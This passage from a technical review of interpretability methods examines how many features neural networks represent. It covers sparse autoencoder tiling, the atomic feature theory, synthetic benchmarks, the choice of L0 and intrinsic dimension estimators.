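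At the optimum, adding one more latent to any feature lowers the loss by the same amount, so $n_i\propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. The number of features that receive at least one latent grows in proportion to $m$ if $\alpha<\beta$, but only as $m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ if $\beta<\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, ten times as many latents cover only about five times as many features.

One curved feature can be enough to cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents tiled the curved feature.

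Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in practice. For hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, they measured $\beta$ at roughly 0.05, low enough for tiling to be a serious problem. But when the feature's strength also varied, so that the points filled a thick shell, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Features in language models seem to vary in strength, which is the best reason to think tiling is limited.

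The evidence on $\alpha$ is weaker. In a few SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, the frequencies of the latents fell with slopes between −0.57 and −0.74 on a log-log plot. Michaud and colleagues take this to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 if latents correspond to features one to one. But their formula gives a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and tiling wouldn't slow the discovery of features.

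They also looked for tiling directly, since latents that cover one curve should have close neighbors. In a Gemma SAE with about 262,000 latents, between 10 and 100 had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and all of those neighbors were dead. Close neighbors were much more common in an SAE for an image model, but some of them may be duplicates.

### The atomic theory

By 2026 many researchers had concluded from splitting and seed instability that SAEs don't recover any fixed list of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng et al., October 2026) argues instead that a fixed list can exist even though SAEs of different sizes look different, because each SAE recovers only the part of the list that its size allows.

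The theory has a single postulate. There is a list of $M$ directions of length 1, called atoms, such that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ of them with strengths $z_i(x)\ge0$:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}z_i(x)\,a_i$$

The strengths must also be recoverable from the activation. Peng and colleagues therefore require a constant $\gamma>0$ such that $\|Av\|\ge\gamma\|v\|$ for every coefficient vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries, where $A$ is the matrix of atoms. Two different descriptions with $K$ atoms each can differ in up to $2K$ entries. If they gave the same activation, $A$ would map their difference to zero, which the condition rules out.

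The uniqueness theorem applies to any dictionary that describes every activation exactly and meets the same recoverability condition as the atoms. Such a dictionary cannot have a lower maximum number of active entries than the atoms do, and if it is shorter, its maximum must be at least twice theirs. If it has the same length and the same maximum as the atoms, it must be the same list.

The proof for this last case relies on intersections of spaces. Because the atoms occur in all combinations and with varied strengths, the space spanned by any $K$ atoms must equal the space spanned by some $K$ entries of the rival dictionary. If two sets of $K$ atoms share only "dog", their spaces meet in one line, the direction of "dog". The corresponding spaces in the rival dictionary must meet in the same line, so the rival dictionary must also contain "dog".

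Peng and colleagues illustrate the result with a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree" to save a word. But to describe a tree on its own, they would then have to combine "sidewalktree" with another word, such as "nosidewalk". Once situations are varied enough, invented combinations no longer make descriptions shorter.

However, the theorem doesn't rule out a dictionary with more than $M$ entries and the same number active at once, since useless directions can always be added to a correct dictionary. It establishes that a true number $M$ exists under the postulate, but it doesn't show how to tell when an SAE has reached it.

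### What an undersized SAE should recover

The theory's second main result, the recovery principle, concerns SAEs with fewer latents than there are atoms. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active, with the atoms sorted from most to least common, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms after the $m$-th. Then an SAE with $m$ latents recovers every atom for which

$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

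where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$.

The argument starts from a dictionary that contains just the $m$ most common atoms. Its error comes only from the atoms it leaves out, so the error is at most $K\,T(m)$. A trained SAE whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible must therefore also have a small error, which means it describes common combinations of atoms accurately. Intersecting those combinations isolates the individual atoms, much as in the uniqueness proof.

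The result requires that each atom in any pair sometimes occur without the other, that strengths vary smoothly, and that the SAE allow exactly $K$ active latents. A separate theorem covers hierarchies, in which "terrier" never occurs without "dog". In this case, the SAE still identifies when each atom is active but may not recover its exact direction, because the "terrier" latent can contain a negative amount of "dog" if the "dog" latent becomes stronger to compensate.

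The guarantee is weak. If the probabilities follow a power law with exponent 2, so that $p_i = c/i^2$, all atoms after the $m$-th have a combined probability of about $c/m$. The guarantee then covers atoms only up to a constant times $\sqrt m$, which is on the order of 362 atoms for an SAE with 131,072 latents and 64 for one with 4,096.

Even those figures leave out the constant $C$. In the published proof, $C$ exceeds 10¹⁵ when eight atoms are active at a time, so the theorem taken literally covers no atoms at these sizes. The proof wasn't designed to give a tight constant, and the theorem is better read as a qualitative prediction that common features should appear early and stay as the SAE grows.

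SAEs trained on simulated atoms did much better than the guarantee. Peng and colleagues used 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time and selection frequencies that followed a power law with exponent 1.6. When the SAEs had the correct number of active latents, an average of 94% to 96% of the latents at each size could be matched by when they were active to latents in every larger SAE.

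### Testing the theory on 18 dictionaries

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained nine SAEs for each model, doubling the number of latents each time from 512 to 131,072. The limit on active latents, $k$, rose from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest.

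Two latents counted as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Each latent could have only one match in any comparison, and a latent persisted if it had a match in every larger SAE. Chance can't explain these matches, because unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

| SAE size | Larger SAEs to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Shared with a second Gemini SAE of the same size |
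|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) | 470 (92%) |
| 4,096 | 5 | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) | 3,564 (87%) |
| 32,768 | 2 | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) | 17,856 (54%) |

About 70% of the directions at size 4,096 reappeared in all five larger SAEs, which is strong evidence against the view that larger dictionaries simply replace broad features with narrower ones. At size 32,768, fewer than half persisted, but changing only the random seed removed nearly as many matches. When the researchers compared latents by their activity on the texts instead of by their directions, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents at size 4,096 persisted.

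We can't tell which latents in the largest SAE persist, because there is no larger SAE to match them against. But each of the 15,881 persistent Gemini latents at size 32,768 matches a different latent in the largest SAE. That is about 44 times the 362 atoms guaranteed for an exponent of 2. The gap suggests that the guarantee is very loose. It does not show that the theory has passed a precise numerical test, because neither the exponent nor the constant is known for real embeddings.

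The more important result for counting features is that the number of persistent latents kept rising, by a factor of 5.3 for Gemini and 4.5 for Nemotron between SAE sizes 4,096 and 32,768. Part of this growth is an artifact, because latents in the larger SAE had to pass only two comparisons instead of five, but there is no sign of a plateau.

#### Frequency and training data

As the theory predicts, common latents were more likely to persist. At sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen nonpersistent one 80% to 92% of the time. But this is only weak evidence for the theory over its rivals, because any SAE has more examples to learn from when a direction is common.

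The test across training data is more informative. The overlap of 26% to 59% mentioned earlier was between dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different text collections. Principal components from the same collections overlapped by at most 15%, with a median of 1%. If the matches came only from similarities between the collections, principal components should have matched more often too. The 59% is also fairly high, given that two Gemini SAEs with twice as many latents, differing only in their seed, shared 54%.

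Larger SAEs also kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones and added a long tail of rare ones. When the researchers ran k-means on the same embeddings, the clusters became smaller as their number rose. Some of this difference arises because each text belongs to only one cluster but can activate up to 128 latents. The difference still fits the idea that an SAE can represent "food" and "hash browns" at the same time.

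### Splitting as a result of too few active latents

If atoms are stable, the theory has to explain why SAEs split features at all. Peng and colleagues do so with an example about pets. A text about cats has the activation $a_{\text{pet}}+a_{\text{cat}}$, and a text about dogs has $a_{\text{pet}}+a_{\text{dog}}$. The best dictionary depends on how many latents are available:

| Latents available | Directions, before scaling to length 1 | Active per text | Exact? | Does one latent respond to every pet? |
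|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 1 | Yes | No |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The general "pet" latent exists in the smallest dictionary, disappears in the middle one and returns in the largest. Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions "molecules". A molecule can also combine features that merely tend to occur together. One latent in the Gemini SAE of size 4,096 responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the SAE of size 131,072 had a separate latent for each.

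For "pet" to return, the SAE needs a third latent and must allow two latents to be active per text. If it allows only one, the two mixed latents remain the best solution however large the dictionary becomes. Too tight a limit on active latents can therefore cause splitting at any dictionary size.

Words beginning with "a" followed this pattern. The researchers selected the Gemini latent that best identified such words at each size and recorded how often it was active:

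| SAE size | Limit on active latents | Words beginning with "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The limit changed along with the size, so this table can't separate their effects. When Peng and colleagues also gave the smaller SAEs a limit of 128, the dip in the middle disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from limits that are too tight. The control supports that explanation but weakens their original prediction that a lost feature returns because the dictionary has grown, since the larger limit alone could have brought it back.

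On this account, the eleven San Francisco latents in the largest Claude SAE each combine a shared feature with other features, and a weaker sparsity penalty would have separated them. Nobody has retrained those SAEs to check. Raising the limit doesn't always help. With a limit of 128, the share of Gemini latents at size 4,096 that persisted fell from 73% to 59%. The right limit probably depends on the size of the dictionary. Tests with planted features show more clearly that a wrong limit can also distort the features in other ways.

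The pet example also shows that a persistent latent isn't necessarily a pure feature. The direction for "pet + cat" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with pure "pet", just enough to count as a match. A stricter rule, which discards any latent with more than one possible partner, would reject this match because "pet + dog" matches "pet" equally well. In the comparison across training data, the stricter rule hardly changed the result, with 25% to 57% of directions still matching. But neither rule would detect a mixture that stayed the same in every dictionary.

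Another limitation of comparing directions is that two similar directions need not represent the same feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* contains a construction in which all the features have nearly the same direction, yet a dot product can still read each one accurately. This works because the reading directions differ from the storage directions, and each reading direction is nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of all other features. The construction requires long vectors, and there is no evidence that networks use it, but the possibility is a good reason to compare the latents' activity as well.

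### What a sweep yields

Under the atomic theory's assumptions, the number of features that stay stable across a sweep of dictionary sizes is a lower bound on the number of atoms. Rare atoms appear only in larger dictionaries, so we can't tell from the features found so far how many remain. For the Gemini model, the bound would be about 15,900 features for the texts in the experiment.

This count is a lower bound only if each persistent latent corresponds to a different atom. The theorems show that common atoms persist, but they don't establish this correspondence. It can fail in the layer with 20 languages and 5 topics. If an SAE may use only one latent per text, every dictionary with at least 100 latents will learn the same 100 language-topic combinations. The sweep would then show perfect agreement and a clear plateau at 100, although the layer has only 25 features. An analyst should therefore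 repeat the sweep with different limits on active latents and count only the features that persist at every limit.

The results may also not carry over from embedding models to the generative language models that most auditors care about. An embedding model produces one vector that summarizes a finished text, while a generative model computes a new activation at every token and layer, and those activations also carry information about what to write next. Peng and colleagues describe tests on such activations as a natural next step.

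## Testing feature counts where the true features are known

The sweep on Gemini embeddings suggested a lower bound of about 15,900 features, but nobody can check it because nobody knows how many features the model represents. Researchers can instead test the method on artificial activations generated from features they chose themselves, and see whether it recovers those features. The 2022 experiment with 512 features worked this way. Newer tests of this kind are larger and more realistic, but most of them measure the quality of the recovered features rather than the accuracy of the count.

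### Building a planted test

A planted test of a count has five steps:

1. Choose $N$ directions $d_1,\dots,d_N$ in $D$ dimensions, usually at random. Decide how often each feature is active, how strong it is when active, and which features tend to occur together.
2. Draw a set of active features with strengths $c_i$ and compute the activation $\mathbf{a}=\sum_i c_i d_i+\mathbf{b}$, where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Repeat this millions of times.
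3. Run the estimator on the activations alone, without using $N$ or any other planted quantity to choose its settings.
4. Match what it found to the true features, one to one, and score the result.
5. Repeat with other values of $N$ and several random seeds for each.

Step 3 is easy to violate. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that the earlier method of splitting weights into components recovered planted mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings. One of those settings was the expected number of active components per input, which nobody would know for a real model. The subcomponents from the paper's new method were easy to group, but only because the researchers already knew the mechanisms.

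It also helps to include a case where the answer is certain. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes small networks that had to store between 20 and 160 features in 20 dimensions. With 20 features, each can have its own dimension, so none should be in superposition. But in the first run, 82% of them appeared to be in superposition when each feature was inactive 99% of the time, because the networks hadn't trained for long enough. Without the 20-feature case, this error could have been mistaken for a real result.

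### Scoring the match

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use several scores, because a dictionary can be right in one respect and wrong in another. For $L$ latents with directions $w_j$, an algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The matched cosine similarity is the average over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{paired}}|\cos(w_j,d_i)|$$

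Uniqueness is the number of different true features that are nearest to at least one latent, divided by $L$, so it falls when several latents share the same nearest feature. Precision is the share of examples with a latent active on which its nearest feature is also active, and recall is the share of examples with that feature active on which the latent is also active. The F1 score is their harmonic mean. Explained variance measures only reconstruction. It is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

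The earlier example about pets shows how far these can diverge. Suppose half of all texts are about cats and half about dogs, the "pet" feature always has strength 1.1, and "cat" and "dog" have strength 1 when active. A dictionary with just two latents, one for each kind of text, gets these scores:

| Score | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1.00 | Each latent reproduces its texts exactly |
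| Matched cosine similarity | 0.71 | Both latents are mixtures |
| Uniqueness | 0.50 | Both are nearest to "pet" |
| Precision | 1.00 | "Pet" is always active |
| Recall | 0.50 | Each latent misses half of the pets |

None of the scores measures whether the number of latents is right. Because the matched similarity divides by the smaller of $L$ and $N$, two perfect latents would score 1 even if there were 16,384 features to find. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines a stricter standard, full recovery, for the case where the true number of features is unknown. The latents must reproduce the true strengths, in any order, and any extra latents must always be zero. An SAE that met this standard would also give the right count, because exactly $N$ of its latents would ever be active.

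### 16,384 features in 768 dimensions

Some earlier tests with planted features had fewer than ten independent ones. The standard version of SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap to a similar degree in a language model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

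The features differ greatly in frequency, from about 40% of inputs for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest, and an average input has 34 active. Some tend to occur together. Some are arranged in 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

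Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs of SAE on 200 million of these activations. Besides the standard design with a sparsity penalty, they tested:

- **BatchTopK**, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs;
- **JumpReLU**, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent;
- **Matryoshka**, a BatchTopK design in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activations without the rest;
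- **matching pursuit**, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each from what remains.

No design recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered them best, with an F1 of at most about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more variance but recovered the features less well, probably because crowded directions allow more ways to build an activation from the wrong ones.

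Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the fault lies in the SAEs and their training, since the features here really are directions. That seems right, but the SAEs were also too small. They had 4,096 latents, a quarter of what they needed, and an SAE with too few latents can lower its error by mixing features. The researchers chose this size deliberately because they assume that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features, and they want designs that find clean features anyway.

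The standard benchmark tests the quality of the features an SAE finds, but it can't test an estimate of the total number of features. A perfect SAE would find 4,096 features and give no information about the other 12,288. The benchmark also doesn't cover very rare features, because even the rarest one is active in about 100,000 of the training samples.

### The wrong number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE's L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns incorrect features. Many researchers instead treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

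The main toy model has 50 features with random correlations, and 11 are active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected.

A simplified case explains the mixing. Suppose an SAE activates its latent for feature A, but the limit leaves no room for a latent for feature B. B has strength 1 when active, which happens on 60% of inputs with A and 20% of inputs without it. The SAE's constant term can add 0.2 of B to every reconstruction. If the latent for A contains nothing else, the average squared error along B's direction, on inputs with A, is

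$$0.6\times0.8^2+0.4\times0.2^2=0.40$$

If the latent also contains 0.4 of B, the reconstruction includes 0.6 of B, and the error falls to

$$0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2=0.24$$

The best amount to mix in is the difference between the two frequencies, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The difference is negative for features that tend not to occur together. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

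In the toy model, the trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the 50 correct directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. Anyone who followed the standard practice of comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would have rejected the correct SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. Raising L0 later doesn't fully fix this. SAEs that began with an L0 of 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong features, whereas SAEs that began at 20 and came down to 11 learned the right ones.

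#### Finding L0 on a real model

Latents that mix the same features have more similar directions. The researchers therefore propose measuring the average similarity between all pairs of the $h$ latents,

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(w_i,w_j)|$$

and looking for the L0 at which it is lowest. In the toy model the minimum was at 11, as it should be. JumpReLU SAEs needed even less help, because a wide range of penalties led them to an L0 close to 11.

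The results were less sharp on language models. The researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but one Gemma curve was nearly flat over a long stretch, so the "elbow", the point just before the similarity rises sharply at low L0, was a more useful guide. In both models the elbow was at an L0 of about 200. The SAEs also did best there at sparse probing, a test of whether a simple classifier can detect a known concept from a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they probably mix features.

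Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, and only alongside other evidence. There may not be a single correct value, since in another Gemma layer an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others.

Knowing the right L0 isn't enough to determine the total number of features, but using an SAE with the wrong L0 affects any count of them, because the count then includes mixtures of features. Description length may not solve this problem. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, it can't be used to select L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because it is only meant to compare SAEs that reconstruct about equally well.

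### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

A correct L0 and dictionary size do not guarantee that an SAE recovers the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave their SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

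When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly. A plain TopK SAE, which keeps exactly 20 latents on every input, recovered 99.9%, so the features were recoverable but the other designs had learned something else. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the rest 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

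Wrong directions can still reconstruct much of an activation. In a 100-dimensional space, even 20 arbitrary directions would capture about 20% of an unrelated vector's squared length. An SAE can capture far more because it can pick a different 20 out of 3,200 directions for each activation.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench. Here similarity means the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents.

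| Design | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Similarity, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Similarity, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Two designs reached an explained variance of 0.89, which would usually be considered good, but a similarity of only about 0.5. The L0 settings of 20 and 100 may be partly responsible, since neither is close to the true average of 34. Every design did worse at 20 than at 100, which fits the finding that setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high. The ranking of designs is also unstable. Matryoshka SAEs came last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own experiments, which used other settings and one-to-one matching.

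#### Random baselines on a real model

On real activations nobody can measure recovery, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether SAEs need to learn much to score well. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with one part held at random values. A frozen decoder has random directions that never change, and a frozen encoder has random rules for when each latent responds. In the "soft-frozen" version, every direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

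| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. In a separate test of interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each latent, and a second instance used the description to predict when the latent would be active. The predictions were 90% accurate for trained latents and 88% for soft-frozen ones.

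That last result undermines using the number of interpretable latents as a count of concepts, because a dictionary that has barely changed from its random initialization would give nearly the same number.

But the soft-frozen directions are only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature, which is more than the trained BatchTopK SAEs averaged on SynthSAEBench. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the causal editing score was 0.68, and with completely random directions it was 0.55. Learning the directions therefore helps, although a small adjustment seems to provide most of the benefit. Fully trained SAEs also did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, though the gaps are small.

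Shi and colleagues reply that the parts that aren't frozen still learn, so the baselines limit what a high score proves about the directions but don't show that SAEs learn nothing. They also cite an experiment by Makelov and others on how GPT-2 Small identifies who received something in a sentence, in which a frozen decoder was markedly worse at controlling the model's answer. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data, report the same scores for them, use several seeds where possible and look at the gap on each score separately.

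### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Many of these indirect scores come from SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs on language models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its tests, first by running each one five times on the same SAE. If the results have a standard deviation of $s$, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about $3.93s$ before the difference is reliable. The required difference was under 0.01 for the best version of sparse probing, which uses 113 data sets, but 0.083 for one setting of the targeted probe perturbation test, where the average score was only 0.094.

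Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents most relevant to one category, such as a profession, and checks that a classifier for that category loses more accuracy than classifiers for the others. A related test, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data where all doctors are men, and checks whether deleting latents removes the bias. At some settings, both scores fell during SAE training, as if an untrained SAE were better.

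Chanin then built versions of three tests for SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and applied them to 35 trained SAEs and an "oracle" with 4,096 of the true directions and exactly the right strengths. At the standard setting, 11 of the 35 SAEs beat the oracle on spurious correlation removal. Targeted probe perturbation, also at its standard setting, ranked the SAEs no better than chance, with a rank correlation of −0.03 with the matched cosine similarity. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of up to 0.87. But an SAE could get a near-perfect probing score with rather poor directions. When the task was to detect a single planted feature, nearly all the SAEs scored above 99%, even though their matched similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

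Chanin advises researchers to stop using the two deletion tests and to add more data sets to the others. The case against the deletion tests is strong because they failed on both real and planted activations. The support for sparse probing is weaker because part of it depends on SynthSAEBench, which Chanin helped design. The soft-frozen SAEs came closest to the trained ones on the interpretability and causal editing tests. Chanin couldn't check those two tests against planted features because they need real text or a real language model.

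### Plotting the estimate against the true number

A proper test of a counting method would plot its estimates against the true number of features. Researchers would plant a known number of features, doubling it from, say, 500 up to 64,000, and generate several data sets for each number. The method would have to set its own dictionary size and L0. Error bars would show how much its estimates vary between data sets and seeds.

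An accurate estimator would stay close to the diagonal. One that always returned about 6,000 would look accurate in a single test with 6,000 features, but it would appear as a flat line on the graph. An estimator that found half of the features would still be useful if that share stayed the same when feature frequencies and correlations changed, because the user could double its answer.

Mahon and Lapata's test with 1 to 50 planted groups came fairly close to this for clusters. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues did part of this for features in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025). They trained 100 toy networks, each of which passed 20 features through 5 neurons, and varied how sparse the features were. They then trained an SAE with 40 latents on each network and calculated an effective number of features from how active each latent was. These counts had a correlation of 0.94 with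 the reference values.

Those reference values were effective numbers calculated from the networks' weights, not the planted 20. This was sensible, because a toy network may drop some of the features it receives, which would make 20 the wrong answer. But the correlation of 0.94 doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, since doubling them all would leave it unchanged. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, because the absolute number depends on the SAE.

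Networks trained on board games are more realistic than toy models, and researchers know much of what such a network has to represent. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and others of SAEs trained on a chess network. The best SAEs scored 0.48 on coverage of a list of board properties, compared with 0.98 for classifiers trained with labels. SAEs trained on a network with random weights scored 0.11. This is good evidence that SAEs find real features and miss many others. But the list covers only some of what the network may represent, so the study can't provide a true total either.

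Artificial activations avoid both problems because the experimenter sets the true number of features. The SynthSAEBench software already lets users change this number, and a standard SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one high-end GPU. Testing eight true feature counts with six dictionary sizes, five values of L0 and three seeds would require 720 SAEs, or about 180 to 240 GPU-hours at the standard size and more for larger dictionaries.

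## Intrinsic dimension and effective numbers of features

Estimating intrinsic dimension takes far less compute than training hundreds of SAEs, because it requires only the distances between activations. Each measurement in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) took less than an hour per model. Many researchers use intrinsic dimension, the number of local coordinates needed to describe the activations, as a measure of how complex a layer's representations are. Effective numbers are related statistics that summarize how evenly a layer spreads its activity over directions or latents. Neither intrinsic dimension nor an effective number is a count of clusters or features.

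### Estimating dimension from neighbor distances

On a curve, doubling the radius around a point roughly doubles the number of data points inside it. On a surface it multiplies the number by 4, and in $d$ dimensions by $2^d$. The common estimators aim at the limit of this growth rate, the pointwise dimension:

$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\ln P(r)}{\ln r}$$

Here $P(r)$ is the probability that an activation falls within distance $r$ of $x$.

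TwoNN, a widely used estimator, needs just two distances per point. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced it. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors, and assume that the data have the same density everywhere out to $r_2$. The nearest neighbor is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. A ball with a radius $\mu$ times smaller has $\mu^{-d}$ of the volume, so

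$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>\mu\right)=\mu^{-d}$$

The density has canceled out. It follows that $\ln(r_2/r_1)$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$, and the estimate from $n$ points is one divided by the average log ratio:

$$\hat d=\frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}$$

If the average log ratio is 0.05, the second neighbor is typically about 5% farther away than the first, and the estimated dimension is 20. If the average is 0.001, the difference is about 0.1% and the estimate is 1,000.

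The older maximum likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel applies the same reasoning to $k$ neighbors. If $T_j$ is the distance to the $j$th neighbor, each of the nearer neighbors is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $T_k$, so the average of $\ln(T_k/T_j)$ is again $1/d$:

$$\hat d(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

This gives a separate estimate at every point. Analysts usually combine these estimates by taking their harmonic mean, which for $k=2$ gives the TwoNN formula.

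Gride, which Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, compares more distant neighbors, usually the $2k$th with the $k$th. Their ratio $\mu$ has the density

$$f(\mu)=\frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,\mu^{(2k-1)d+1}}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a normalizing constant. With $k=1$ this is TwoNN again. For larger $k$ no formula gives the best $d$, so software searches for it numerically.

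Using more distant neighbors makes the estimate less sensitive to noise. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points over a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. In random subsets of about 1,000 points, the estimate was 2. With more points, the neighbors were so close together that their distances mostly reflected the noise, and the estimate rose. Each estimate is correct for the scale at which it was measured, so analysts vary $k$ or the sample size and look for a range over which the estimate is stable. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) reports estimates from a quarter of the data for this reason. The drawback of a larger $k$ is that the density has to be constant over a wider region.

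### Why high dimensions come out too low

With 10,000 independent points, random sampling gives the estimate a relative error of about 1% in any dimension, because the standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean. Sampling error is therefore not the main obstacle.

Small systematic errors distort the estimate much more. If the average log ratio is 0.001 too high, an estimate of 20 drops to 19.6, but an estimate of 1,000 drops to 500. If it is 0.01 too high, they drop to 16.7 and 91.

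Errors of this size are hard to avoid because even a point's nearest neighbors are far away. Halving the distance to them takes $2^d$ times as many points, which is about a million times as many in 20 dimensions and $10^{301}$ times in 1,000. If 5,000 points are scattered evenly through a 1,000-dimensional ball of radius 1, nearly all of them lie close to the surface, a typical pair is 1.41 apart, and a point's nearest neighbor is still about 1.33 away. A sphere of that radius around a point extends far outside the data, so the number of points inside it grows much more slowly than $r^{1000}$ as its radius $r$ increases. By a rough calculation, the average log ratio would be about 0.005 instead of 0.001, which gives an estimated dimension of about 200.

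Facco and colleagues tested their method on shapes of known dimension, with 2,500 points per shape. They estimated $d$ by fitting a line to the sorted log ratios, first with all the points and then without the 10% that had the largest ratios.

| Data | True dimension | Estimate, all points | Estimate, largest ratios removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) | 2 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Cube | 14 | 14.09 | 13.91 |
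| Cloud with many distant outliers | 20 | 6.05 | 22.16 |

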